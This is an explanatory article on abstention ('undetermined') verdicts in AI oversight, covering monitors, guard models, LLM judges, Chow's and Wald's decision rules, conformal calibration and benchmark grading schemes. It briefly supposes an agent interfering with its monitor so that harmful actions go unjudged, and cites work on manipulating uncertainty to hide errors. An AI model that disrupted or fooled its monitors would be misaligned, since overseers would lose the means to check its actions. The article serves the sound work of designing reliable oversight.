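# The "could not determine" verdict in AI oversight

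## What an oversight verdict is and how it can be missing

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does, either while it works or afterwards from its records. Developers leave much of this checking to other software because AI systems produce far more output than people can read. In March 2026, for example, IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI had run a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of work records.

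A check normally ends in a verdict of pass if it found the case acceptable, or fail if it found a problem. Some cases support neither verdict and are called undetermined. An overseer abstains when it returns "undetermined" instead of pass or fail. Many tools offer only pass and fail, so they collapse an undetermined case, meaning they record it as one or the other.

### Four kinds of tool

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or sending emails. A monitor reads what the agent does, either as it runs or in the log afterwards, and raises alarms. A safety classifier, also called a guard model, labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of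 how language models decline to answer, describes probes that predict whether a model's answer will be right and others that separate answerable from unanswerable questions. An LLM judge is a large language model that follows written instructions to grade outputs or decide on proposed actions.

One program can be both a monitor and an LLM judge, because "monitor" describes a job and "LLM judge" describes a way of building something to do it. The more important difference between overseers is the evidence they receive. A probe receives activations but not the files an agent changed, and a judge that receives only a transcript cannot inspect the disk.

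### From evidence to action

Most of these tools turn evidence into a score, such as a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that the agent did harm, and then use a threshold to turn the score into a verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.8 is a fail. With two thresholds, at 0.3 and 0.7, the scores in between are undetermined. An LLM judge often writes the verdict directly, without a score, and the wording of its instructions then sets the threshold.

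Wen and colleagues write down a version of this for a model that decides whether to answer a question. For a question x and a draft answer y there are three scores, each between 0 and 1: a(x) for whether anyone could answer the question, c(x, y) for the model's confidence in its draft, and h(x, y) for how well question and answer accord with human values. The model declines whenever

a(x) < θ₁ or c(x, y) < θ₂ or h(x, y) < θ₃,

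where the three θ are thresholds that the designer sets. The result is a single yes or no. It comes out the same whether the question had no answer, the model was unsure or the request was dangerous, and whoever receives it cannot tell which. An overseer built this way has the same defect: it can abstain, but nobody learns what would help.

The last step is the action: allow, block, run again, or send to a person. Verdict and action are easy to confuse, and some systems now assign them to separate components. *TRACE* (2026) describes one that fills in product details in a catalogue. Its judge marks each proposed detail as pass, fail, "unverified" (no evidence confirms it) or "uncertain" (the evidence conflicts). A separate rule writes the passed and unverified details into the catalogue, blocks the failed ones and sends the uncertain ones to a person. It also blocks any detail that the proposing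 agent reported with low confidence. The operator can change this rule without changing the verdicts.

The recorded verdict on an undetermined case should be the same whether the operator uses a fail-open rule, which lets the case through, or a fail-closed rule, which blocks it until someone resolves it. Publishing an unverified detail is tolerable when the detail is minor, such as the colour of a kettle, but on a production server the operator may prefer to fail closed.

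### Four reasons for a missing verdict

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clean up a project, and the agent deletes a folder called `data_old`. A monitor has to return a verdict on the deletion. It can end up without one in four different ways.

**The monitor produced no score.** It crashed, the company that hosts its model rejected the request, or someone lost the log. There is nothing to compare with a threshold, and the missing score isn't evidence of how the agent behaved. If the log survives, rerunning the monitor is enough. Otherwise, the agent has to repeat the whole task, and since it may act differently the second time, the original deletion stays unjudged.

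*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of confirmation bias in judges that inspect an agent's work, includes instructions for the judge to separate the agent's errors from infrastructure faults, such as truncated tool output, and to treat whatever it could not verify as uncertain, "neither auto-failed nor credited as met". A measurement can also be void when the evaluator did return an answer. In *EIO-Agents* (2026), a jury of several evaluators assessed agents and had to cite evidence. Across the records of three agents, 77 jury decisions were marked "evidence invalid" and treated as faults of the evaluator. Of these, 70 rested only on a quotation that appears in no source, and 7 rested only on the user's own message.

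**The evidence is weak or conflicting.** In this case, the monitor works and the log is complete. One developer wrote in the project notes in March that the `data_old` folder was disposable, but another wrote in May that the training data had moved there. The monitor returns 0.55. A better checker might settle this by comparing the dates of the notes and tracing the scripts in the log that load files from the folder.

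Conflicting evidence can be resolved only if something in it favours one side, such as a date, a more reliable source or a narrower claim. Otherwise "conflicting" is the correct final record. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) examined how LLM judges handle such cases in fact checking, using a benchmark whose labels include "conflicting" and "not enough evidence" as well as "supported" and "refuted". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. A panel of three judges was given both pieces of evidence and returned "refuted" with a mean confidence of 0.96.

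A band of middling scores would not have caught that case. The panel picked a side on 18.7% of the 150 claims that the benchmark labels as conflicting, although its instructions described the right label in detail and forbade picking a side. Xu began but did not finish a new audit of those labels, so the accuracy of this rate depends on the benchmark's own annotation.

**The standard is in dispute.** Suppose reviewers agree that an agent told to "clean up" deleted an old, unused folder without asking. One reviewer reads "clean up" as permission, while another holds that an agent must ask before any deletion it cannot undo. A clearer rule would help, such as a sentence in the agent's instructions on when it must ask, though reasonable people may still disagree about what that sentence should say. A stronger monitor or a longer log would not help.

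**The available evidence cannot settle the question.** This time the rule clearly allows the agent to delete copies but not originals. The log contains the delete command and a message that it succeeded, but it doesn't list the folder's contents or show whether a backup exists. Even a careful reviewer could not tell from this log whether the agent broke the rule.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls this a closed-world limit. A judge confined to the text it receives may lack an observation of the outside world, such as the state of a disk, or a fact that appears neither in the text nor in what the model learned in training. If forced to decide anyway, it relies on its prior expectations and may mark down a valid approach merely because the approach is unfamiliar. The judge, or a person, has to get the missing evidence before deciding, for example by querying the backup server or looking up the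 documentation. If no backup listing exists anywhere, the deletion remains undetermined permanently. Xu distinguishes a shortage of evidence, which further retrieval can fix, from a conflict, in which no evidence was missing.

These cases can look identical from the outside, because a score of 0.5 may come from a mediocre monitor with a good log or an excellent monitor with a useless one. A tool with only two verdicts cannot return even a 0.5. For example, *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) studies verifiers that accept or reject an agent's next step before the agent carries it out, and that attach a reason code to each rejection. In one setting, a verifier rejected 29 sound steps. For 14 of them, the reason code meant that the verifier needed another observation or that the evidence did not support the step. Those 14 counted as findings against the agent, but some may have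 been abstentions that the verifier had no other way to record.

### Refusals, ties, inapplicable checks and medium severity

A refusal is something the overseen model does. If a user tells the coding agent to wipe a colleague's disk and the agent declines, the monitor can record a pass with complete confidence. The terms are easy to confuse because researchers also use "abstention" for the overseen model. Wen and colleagues define it as any refusal to answer, including a refusal on grounds of harm. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguish two cases within that definition. In a safety refusal, the model declines a request because answering would be unsafe, and in an epistemic abstention, it declines because it cannot answer reliably.

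The researchers also looked for this distinction between refusal and abstention inside three open-weight models. Each behaviour corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and the two directions overlap only in part. Pushing a model along the refusal direction made it cite harm, while pushing it along the abstention direction made it mostly cite missing information or false premises. But suppressing the abstention direction also weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests, so a developer who adjusts one behaviour has reason to retest the other.

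When a model abstains, the overseer may have no doubt about what it did, so the model's abstention is not an abstention by the overseer. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when not to act, and its LLM judge answers yes or no to whether an agent held back. The judge also counts partial abstention, where the agent blocks the problematic step and completes the safe ones. Three human annotators labelled 200 of the responses and agreed unanimously on 91.5% of them, so the verdict on whether an agent abstained is fairly reliable.

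A tie is a finding that neither of two candidates is better. A checker can reach it after examining two runs in which the coding agent deleted the same folder in the same way. If someone lost the log of one run, the checker can't compare the two, and the comparison is undetermined. *Verify by Doing* (2026), in which evaluators inspect the results of several attempts at a task, records supported preferences, ties, unresolved judgments and fallbacks separately.

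"Not applicable" means that there is nothing to check. An agent that deleted nothing cannot have broken a rule about asking before deletion, so no rerun or further evidence is needed. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) handles this with two fields. The first states whether the situation that a rule concerns came up at all. The judge returns "insufficient evidence" only if the situation came up and the agent's response is missing, ambiguous, only partly visible or contaminated by the test apparatus.

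A medium-severity rating describes how serious a problem is. OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of which OpenAI's staff triggered deliberately as tests, and none at the highest level, which covers behavior such as coherent scheming. A moderate alert is a fail verdict that also gives the severity. A single scale becomes ambiguous when it represents both severity and uncertainty. A rating of 5 out of 10 could mean a minor harm that certainly happened or even odds of no harm and a disaster, and a reviewer would treat those two cases very differently.

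### How two benchmarks name the undetermined state

Benchmark designers have begun to include a "could not determine" verdict in their grading, under different names. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) places an AI agent for one simulated workday in an organization whose other members are language models. Its 100 tasks have 566 checks in total, each on one thing the agent must or must not do. An LLM judge reads the records left from the workday and returns pass, fail or "undecidable" on each check. If it returns "undecidable", it must give one of two reasons, "insufficient evidence" or "vague rubric", so that the researchers know whether to look at the run or rewrite the check.

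The label "undecidable" also covers checks about situations that do not exist in the simulated world, which other systems would call "not applicable". The judge is instructed to use the label sparingly, because one undecidable check leaves the whole run without a score. Failures of the test setup have separate labels. A run is "void" if the day's scripted events did not take place as written. When a run hit a fault that the agent had not caused, most often a missing grade from the judge, the researchers ran it again, up to three tries in all. They excluded the 53 runs out of 6,000 that never received a grade.

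*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on structural engineering. The agent must build a computable model of a structure, such as a steel frame, analyse it and report on it. Each check is marked pass, fail, "inapplicable" or "unavailable". A check is inapplicable if the scenario does not ask for it. It is unavailable if the scenario asks for it but the result is missing, for example because the run timed out, the log is gone or the software could not parse the output.

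Each scenario specifies in advance which checks apply, so a check with no result because the run crashed cannot be reclassified as not applicable. Of the 50 scenarios that start from images or drawing files, 47 ask the agent to match a reference structure. At three runs each, these give 141 results per system on that check, including any unavailable results, which count as failures.

There is no state for a judge in doubt or for a vague rule. Most of the checks compare numbers and shapes with a reference by fixed tolerances, which leaves little room for either. The exception is a set of checks on the agent's wording, which a language model grades and which Qin and colleagues have not calibrated against professional engineers. The labels of the two benchmarks correspond only roughly:

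| What happened | Barres and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The run broke or records are missing | void, or no grade | unavailable |
| The evidence supports no decision | undecidable (insufficient evidence) | no separate state |
| The rule is vague or contradicts itself | undecidable (vague rubric) | no separate state |
| The situation never arose | undecidable (insufficient evidence) | no separate state |
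| The test does not ask for the check | no separate state | inapplicable |

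## When declining to decide is the best choice

An overseer that can abstain needs a rule for when to do so. The standard rule, which C. K. Chow proposed for pattern recognition in 1970, compares the expected loss from a wrong verdict with the loss from leaving the case open. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form, in which the overseer finds the verdict with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss is greater than the loss from abstaining.

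### Chow's rule with unequal costs

Take again the coding agent that deleted the folder `data_old`. A monitor reads the log and puts the probability that the deletion was a problem at p. A miss costs M, a false alarm costs F, and abstaining costs A, which covers a reviewer's time and the delay. A correct verdict costs nothing. The expected costs are:

- pass: p × M
- fail: (1 − p) × F
- abstain: A

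Passing has a lower expected loss than abstaining when p is below A/M, and failing has a lower expected loss than abstaining when p is above 1 − A/F. If p lies between these two cutoffs, the monitor should abstain.

Suppose the loss is 100 for a miss, because the training data is gone, 10 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. The monitor should pass the deletion if p is below 1/100, or 1%, and fail it if p is above 1 − 1/10, or 90%. It should send anything in between to a reviewer.

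| Probability of a problem | Cost of passing | Cost of failing | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 9.95 | 1 | pass |
| 5% | 5 | 9.5 | 1 | review |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 1 | review |
| 95% | 95 | 0.5 | 1 | fail |

Each cutoff depends on only one kind of error. If the developer cannot tell whether a miss is 50 or 500 times as bad as declining to decide, the lower cutoff could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%, but the upper one stays at 90%.

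With no reviewer available, the monitor needs a single cutoff, where passing and failing have the same expected cost. Setting p × M equal to (1 − p) × F gives p = F/(M + F), which is 10/110, or about 9.1%. At that cutoff, either verdict has an expected cost of M × F/(M + F), which is also about 9.1 with these numbers. At any other probability, one of the verdicts has a lower expected cost than this, so a review that costs more than 9.1 is never the best choice. As the cost of a review rises, the range of probabilities where abstaining is best narrows. It runs from 5% to 50% when a review costs 5, and the two cutoffs meet when a review costs 9.1.

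The calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers instead miss 5% of real problems but raise no false alarms, the expected loss from abstaining becomes 1 + 5p. The lower cutoff hardly changes, but the upper one falls from 90% to 60%, because the reviewer may now approve a case that is probably bad.

### Rough probabilities and unknown costs

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that error costs are usually unknown too.

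As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the rule for abstaining only requires knowing which band a case's probability falls in, not its exact value. If the penalty is 1 for either error and 0.2 for abstaining, the cutoffs are 20% and 80%, so probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. Precision does matter near a cutoff. If the lower cutoff were 1%, for example, a monitor that reports 0.5% for deletions that are harmful 3% of the time would pass cases that a reviewer should see. The developer therefore has to calibrate the monitor's scores before applying the rule.

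Franc and colleagues analyse two alternatives for when the penalty for abstaining is unknown. A developer can set a maximum selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the system gives a verdict when its expected loss is below some cutoff and abstains above it. Choosing a target therefore implicitly sets a penalty for abstaining.

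*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tests the cost-based approach on a public set of 47,837 support tickets. A classifier could send each ticket to one of eight queues or leave it to a person. A correct route cost 0, human triage 1 and a wrong route 5, so automatic routing was worthwhile when the chance of being right was at least 80%. Adding a cutoff, chosen on separate data, to a simple classifier based on word frequencies reduced the average cost per ticket from 0.763 to 0.472 and the share of misrouted tickets from 15.3% to 3.5%. The best cutoff on the classifier's raw score was 0.60 rather than 0.80, because that score was not a true probability.

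Gupta also prompted four small language models in two ways each. The best of the eight setups chose the right queue for only 47.7% of tickets. After recalibration, seven of the eight left every ticket to a person, and the eighth routed 19 of 1,000 itself. In Gupta's words, "abstention does not repair a weak classifier". In 14 of 16 combinations of illustrative costs, the policy chosen on the separate data beat both routing every ticket and routing none.

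### Wald's test: abstaining to collect more evidence

In Chow's rule, abstaining ends the overseer's work on a case. An overseer can also abstain temporarily, collect another observation, and then try again to decide. QuantEcon's lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces this idea to the Second World War, when the US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. In a standard test, the Navy would fire, for example, 1,000 pairs and declare design A superior if it won more than 53% of them, design B superior if A won fewer than 47%, and neither superior if the result fell in between. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few hundred rounds. The statisticians Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis took the problem to Abraham Wald, who published on it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

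After every observation in Wald's test, the tester accepts the hypothesis that there is no problem, rejects it or continues. The tester computes a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the observations so far if there is a problem, divided by their probability if there is none. If the tester will tolerate a false-alarm rate of α and a miss rate of β, they record a fail once the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, a pass once it drops to β/(1 − α), and otherwise make another observation.

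*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies this to AI agents, which may succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next. Suppose a good agent succeeds on 90% of runs and a bad one on 80%, with α at 5% and β at 10%. The ratio starts at 1. Each successful run multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and each failed run multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. The tester fails the agent if the ratio rises to 18 and passes it if the ratio falls to about 0.105. Five failed runs in a row are enough to fail the agent, but passing it takes 20 successes in a row, because a bad agent also succeeds most of the time.

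Bhardwaj estimates that a test with a fixed number of runs would need about 109, while the sequential test needs about 52 on average if the agent is good. For a bad agent, Bhardwaj gives an average of 34, but the formula printed with the example yields about 54. With either figure, the sequential test needs about half as many runs as the fixed test, or fewer.

A second lecture, QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem*, assigns a loss to each observation and derives the best policy, which has two cutoffs on the probability, as in Chow's rule. In its example, the loss is 25 for either error and 1.25 for each observation, and the cutoffs are 25.6% and 79.4%. Simulated decisions that started from even odds took 2.82 observations on average and were right 80% of the time. The lecture also shows that this policy is equivalent to Wald's test, and recounts a proof by Wald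 and Jacob Wolfowitz that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average.

The upper limit on cost from Chow's rule also applies here. Another observation is never worth making once it costs as much as the product of the error costs divided by their sum, which is 12.5 in the lecture's example. It may stop being worthwhile at a much lower cost, because one observation often leaves the case open, whereas under Chow's rule a fixed cost closes the case.

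The optimality proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Separate runs of an agent on the same task roughly satisfy this assumption, but successive steps within one run do not. *E-valuator* (2025) therefore builds a sequential test for the scores a verifier gives an agent at each step, and allows each score to depend on earlier ones. It also notes that waiting is pointless if successful and unsuccessful runs produce the same distribution of scores, because no test on those scores can then beat guessing. This applies to the monitor whose log does not show whether a backup exists.

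A tester can also run out of money before the likelihood ratio reaches either boundary. For tests with a fixed number of runs, Bhardwaj computes a 95% confidence interval around the observed success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the required rate is 85% and the agent succeeds on 90% of its runs. After 50 runs, the interval goes from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive, and it is still inconclusive after 100. After 200 runs at the same success rate, the lower end is just above 85% and the agent passes.

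### The argument for a separate verdict

Chow's and Wald's rules choose what to do. A designer could follow either of them and still log only "pass" and "fail". The argument for a third state in the record goes like this:

1. Evidence sometimes supports neither a pass nor a fail.
2. The reasons for this call for different next steps.
3. A bare pass or fail erases the reason.
4. Therefore the record needs a third state.

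### Does a threshold always settle the matter?

A critic can argue that evidence always supports a verdict. There is always some probability, even if it is only a base rate, and a threshold turns it into a pass or a fail. In the example with losses of 100 and 10, any deletion with a probability above 9.1% is a fail.

This rule is correct for deciding how to act when nobody can review the case, but it produces a misleading record. When the probability of a problem is 10%, the rule gives the deletion a fail, and nine out of ten such fails are false alarms. Blocking all of these deletions is worthwhile because a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. But anyone who later counts the fails as problems found will think the agent is far worse than it is. Barres and colleagues hold fails to a stricter standard in their office benchmark. A failed check should count against the agent only if the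 agent could have known what was expected and could have done it, the check separates good behaviour from bad, the situation arose during the run, and the saved records are enough to decide.

Suppose 0.2% of an agent's deletions are harmful, and the monitor crashes before it reads the log for a particular deletion. Chow's rule with a review penalty of 1 would give a pass, so the record would show a pass for a log that no one had examined. The 0.2% is the rate for the agent's deletions in general and includes no evidence about this one. It also applies only if harmful and harmless deletions are equally likely to crash the monitor. If harmful ones are ten times as likely to crash it, perhaps because the agent interferes with it, the probability of harm rises to about 2%, and the case should go to a reviewer.

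Even a measured probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's success rate might give its next run a 50% chance of success. After 50 successes and 50 failures, the estimate would still be 50%. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such estimates, one more success raises the estimate to 67% for the untested agent but only to 50.5% for the tested one. Another run is therefore much more informative about the untested agent, even though both estimates start at 50%.

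In an extreme case of a score without evidence, Gupta found that GPT-4o-mini, prompted with examples, reported a confidence of 1.0 for every ticket but was correct on 45.9% of them. Recalibration changed every score to 0.48, which is roughly the model's average accuracy but is useless for telling a doubtful ticket from a clear one.

The critic is right that a threshold can always produce a decision. The premise still holds if "supports" means that the evidence about this case justifies recording a finding. A decision based on the consequences of error doesn't require that justification.

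### What if no further step is affordable?

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives an example that supports the claim that different reasons for a failed check call for different steps. An agent must produce a JSON data file, which a checker compares with a specification. The checker reports that a file will not parse. If it is the agent's file, the agent should get the error message and try again. If it is the checker's own reference data, which the agent may not change, trying again is futile and the run should stop. The two files may be identical byte for byte, so the right step depends on who was responsible for the file, which the developer has already declared in the list of files the agent is forbidden to change.

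One objection is that a reason is useless if nobody can act on it. A monitor that must allow or block a payment within milliseconds cannot wait for a person. Under Chow's rule, once the next step costs more than 9.1 in the example, the monitor should choose pass or fail however doubtful the case is.

The objection works for the immediate decision, but it assumes that the next step always carries the same loss, when that loss depends on why the case is undetermined. Suppose again that the monitor has crashed and the base rate of harm is 0.2%. Passing the deletion has an expected loss of 0.2, compared with 1 for a human review. But if the log survives and rerunning the monitor would settle the case at a loss of 0.1, the rerun is the best choice. A developer who knows only that the case is undetermined would assume the next step is a human review and pass the deletion, because they wouldn't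 know that the monitor had crashed and could be rerun.

A recorded reason can also be useful after the payment has gone through. If fifty cases are undetermined because of crashes, the monitor needs repair, and if fifty are undetermined because a rule is vague, the rule needs rewriting. But the objection stands, and a third state is unnecessary, if nobody will ever revisit the cases, compute an error rate from them or improve the checker.

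### Would storing the score be enough?

The strongest objection is that, even if everything so far is correct, storing the score is a simpler remedy, because anyone can use it later to work out which cases were doubtful. If the price of a review rises from 1 to 5, for example, a developer with stored scores can recompute the cutoffs, passing the cases between 1% and 5% and failing those between 50% and 90%. If the developer had stored only "undetermined", there would be no way to tell which cases fall in those ranges.

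Research on language models that decline to answer questions supports this. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to abstain with models whose answers pass through a separate confidence threshold. Training a model to abstain fixes its coverage, the share of questions it answers. With one such method, coverage hardly changed even when the researchers retrained the model with different rewards for abstaining. They then trained models only to answer accurately and left abstention to a probe with an adjustable threshold. At equal coverage, the average error rate was 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than with three methods that train models to abstain. These models answer factual questions rather than oversee agents, but the advantage of an adjustable threshold carries over because it comes from keeping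 the confidence score separate from the decision.

A score alone is still inadequate when nothing was measured. Gupta assigned a confidence of 0 to every reply that the software could not parse. This is sensible for routing tickets, because a confidence of 0 always sends the ticket to a person. But in a file of bare scores, a garbled reply would look the same as a readable one that the model had no confidence in. Gupta's records distinguish the two with a separate tag for parse errors, which is in effect a third state. A score of 50% also doesn't show which kind of doubt lies behind it.

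A record that says only "undetermined" leaves out too much, as does one that says only "pass" or "fail". The record should include the score, if there is one, and a status that gives the reason if there is no verdict. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing the findings of AI research agents, partly does this. Its decisions are pass, refuted, inconclusive and not evaluated, and every inconclusive decision must give either an incomplete audit or statistical uncertainty as the reason. An auditor can finish an incomplete audit but needs more samples to address statistical uncertainty. The software can store "undetermined" directly or derive it from the score and the status, whichever is more convenient.

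A "could not determine" verdict can also do harm if it is too easy to use. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 24 checkers in their own catalogue that reported they could not judge the work when the agent had delivered an empty or malformed file. The checkers had enough information to fail the work, since the agent was responsible for delivering a usable file. As a result, runs stopped when the agent should have had another try. The same flaw distorted a test in which the researchers gave their checkers 233 deliberately damaged pieces of work. They recorded 84 of these as not judged, and leaving out these hard cases made the error rate look perfect. Their remedy is to allow the verdict only if someone invoked the checker incorrectly or if a file that the agent isn't allowed to write is missing or unreadable.

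This remedy suits checkers that apply a fixed test to a file. It would be too narrow for a monitor that reads conflicting notes about a folder, where doubt can remain even though every file is intact. A broader "could not determine" verdict needs another protection against abuse. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny people a service while its accuracy stays high. One proposed defence is to audit whether the reported uncertainty matches the actual error rate.

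### Two actions with a three-valued record

Many overseers can take only two actions. A gate on a production server, for example, either allows a command or blocks it. Its operator can still record all three verdicts by logging whether each blocked command failed or was undetermined. Qin and colleagues count unavailable results as failures but record which ones were unavailable, so other researchers can recount the results under a different rule.

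An overseer can block a command and still record "could not determine", but that verdict is lost if a later report counts every blocked command as a detected attack. Summary statistics can also obscure abstentions without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues note that overall accuracy treats an abstention as a wrong answer, the hallucination rate treats it as a right one, and accuracy minus the hallucination rate scores it halfway between the two. They compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has the lower hallucination rate, 0.05% against 8%, and the second has the higher accuracy, 72% against 4.95%. Neither metric shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain. An overseer can instead report coverage, the share of cases it decides, separately from selective risk, its error rate on those cases.

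A run with an undetermined check can still have a definite result. Suppose a run has ten checks, of which eight pass, one fails and one is undetermined. If a run passes only when every check does, this run has failed whatever the undetermined check would have shown. Under Bhardwaj's rule, any fail makes the whole suite a fail, and the suite is inconclusive only if nothing failed and at least one check was inconclusive. Barres and colleagues instead leave any run with an undecidable check unscored. This excludes some runs that certainly failed, which can make an agent's success rate look better than it is.

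Blocking every undetermined command also means that nobody sees what those commands would have done, so there are no outcomes to show whether the doubt was justified. The operator could run a sample of them in an isolated copy of the server, or have a person investigate a few. Either would be a third action, though only for a small share of cases and only after the gate has blocked the commands.

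## Setting the point at which a judge abstains

Chow's cutoffs apply to probabilities, but a judge reports its confidence in its own pass or fail verdict as a score that may only look like a probability. To choose an abstention threshold, a developer has to compare these scores with labelled cases, whose correct verdicts are already known. The developer accepts a verdict if the confidence reaches the threshold, and otherwise the judge abstains.

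### Calibration and ranking

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To check this, a developer groups labelled cases by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured the calibration error of LLM judges that pick the better of two chatbot answers, and found that the judges were mostly overconfident. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the majority of human annotators on 72.4% of pairs. Its calibration error was 21.7 percentage points when the researchers used the probability it assigned to its own choice, and 21.5 when they asked it to state its confidence. The much smaller Mistral-7B agreed on 61.8% of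 pairs, and its errors were 37 and 41 points.

A useful score has to be calibrated and also rank correct verdicts above wrong ones. A calibrated judge can still give every case the same score, as Gupta's ticket classifier did after recalibration. A common measure of ranking, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities reached 0.64 on the same benchmark.

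### Why a threshold on a raw score guarantees nothing

Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It usually lowers selective risk too, but can raise it. If 100 accepted verdicts include 2 errors and a higher threshold removes 20 verdicts that were all correct, the error rate rises from 2% to 2.5%.

Setting a judge's threshold at 0.90 does not ensure that 90% of accepted verdicts are right. Jung and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using 1,000 random splits of the data. In 42% of the splits, agreement with people reached 90%. On chatbot conversations, with a threshold of 0.85 and a target of 85%, the judge met the target in 0.1% of the splits.

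The researchers also tried tuning the threshold on 500 labelled cases, by taking the lowest one at which the observed error rate was below the target. GPT-4 Turbo then met the target in 47.5% of the splits on summaries and 54.4% on conversations. Taking the lowest threshold leaves the observed error rate just under the target, so the true rate is about as likely to be above the target as below it, and the developer needs to allow a margin for sampling error.

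### Split conformal prediction

One way to get such a margin is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The method returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single verdict. For a judge that chooses between pass and fail, and a tolerated error rate α of 10%, it works like this:

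1. Hold out some labelled cases that played no part in training the judge, for example 99.
2. For each case, compute 1 minus the probability that the judge gave to the correct label. A high number means the judge was badly wrong.
3. Sort the n numbers and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 90th of 99.
4. For a new case, keep every label for which 1 minus the judge's probability is no higher than this cutoff.

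Suppose the cutoff is 0.7, so a label stays in the set if the judge gives it a probability of at least 30%. If the judge puts the probability of a problem at 85%, only "fail" remains, and that is the verdict. If it puts the probability at 55%, both labels remain and the case is undetermined.

The set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even with a poor judge, but more of the sets then contain both labels.

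However, the guarantee applies to all cases taken together, not to the cases the judge decides. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so it never counts as an error. If 80% of the sets contain both labels, the judge decides only the other 20% of cases. The permitted errors, 10% of all cases, could all fall among these, which would make half of the judge's verdicts wrong.

Some abstention methods can control how often a model answers but not how often its answers are right. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the conformal quantile directly to a model's uncertainty scores, a calculation that never uses the correct answers. They therefore use Bayes' rule to derive a second bound, on the share of given answers that are correct. If 70% of all answers are correct, the model answers 80% of questions and the threshold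 keeps 95% of the correct answers, then 0.95 × 0.70 / 0.80, or about 83%, of the answers given are correct. The 70% would be estimated from the labelled sample, so the bound is only as precise as that estimate. With a new uncertainty score based on the model's internal activations, an average of 75% of the answers given were correct across six datasets.

### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), can control selective risk directly. The developer lists candidate thresholds and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the target. A threshold is usable only if the labelled cases provide enough evidence to reject that hypothesis.

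A one-sided binomial test provides the evidence for pass and fail verdicts. Suppose 1 of the judge's 100 accepted verdicts on labelled cases is wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate could be higher. If it were 3.8%, a sample of 100 would contain at most 1 error about 10% of the time, and at any higher rate this would happen less often. The developer can therefore say with 90% confidence that the true rate is at most about 3.8%.

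Suppose a developer has 500 labelled cases, wants a selective risk of at most 5%, and accepts a 10% chance that the procedure picks a threshold that is too low. These are the (invented) results:

| Threshold | Accepted verdicts | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 3.8% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 3.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 5.9% |

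The upper bound at a threshold of 0.85 is above 5%, so the test does not support that threshold. A developer who looked only at the observed rates would still choose it.

Testing several thresholds creates another problem, because each test adds a chance of accepting a bad threshold by luck. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the permitted failure rate among the tests. With four thresholds, each test needs 97.5% confidence instead of 90%. The upper bound on the error rate for 1 error in 100 rises to about 5.4%, and none of the four thresholds qualifies.

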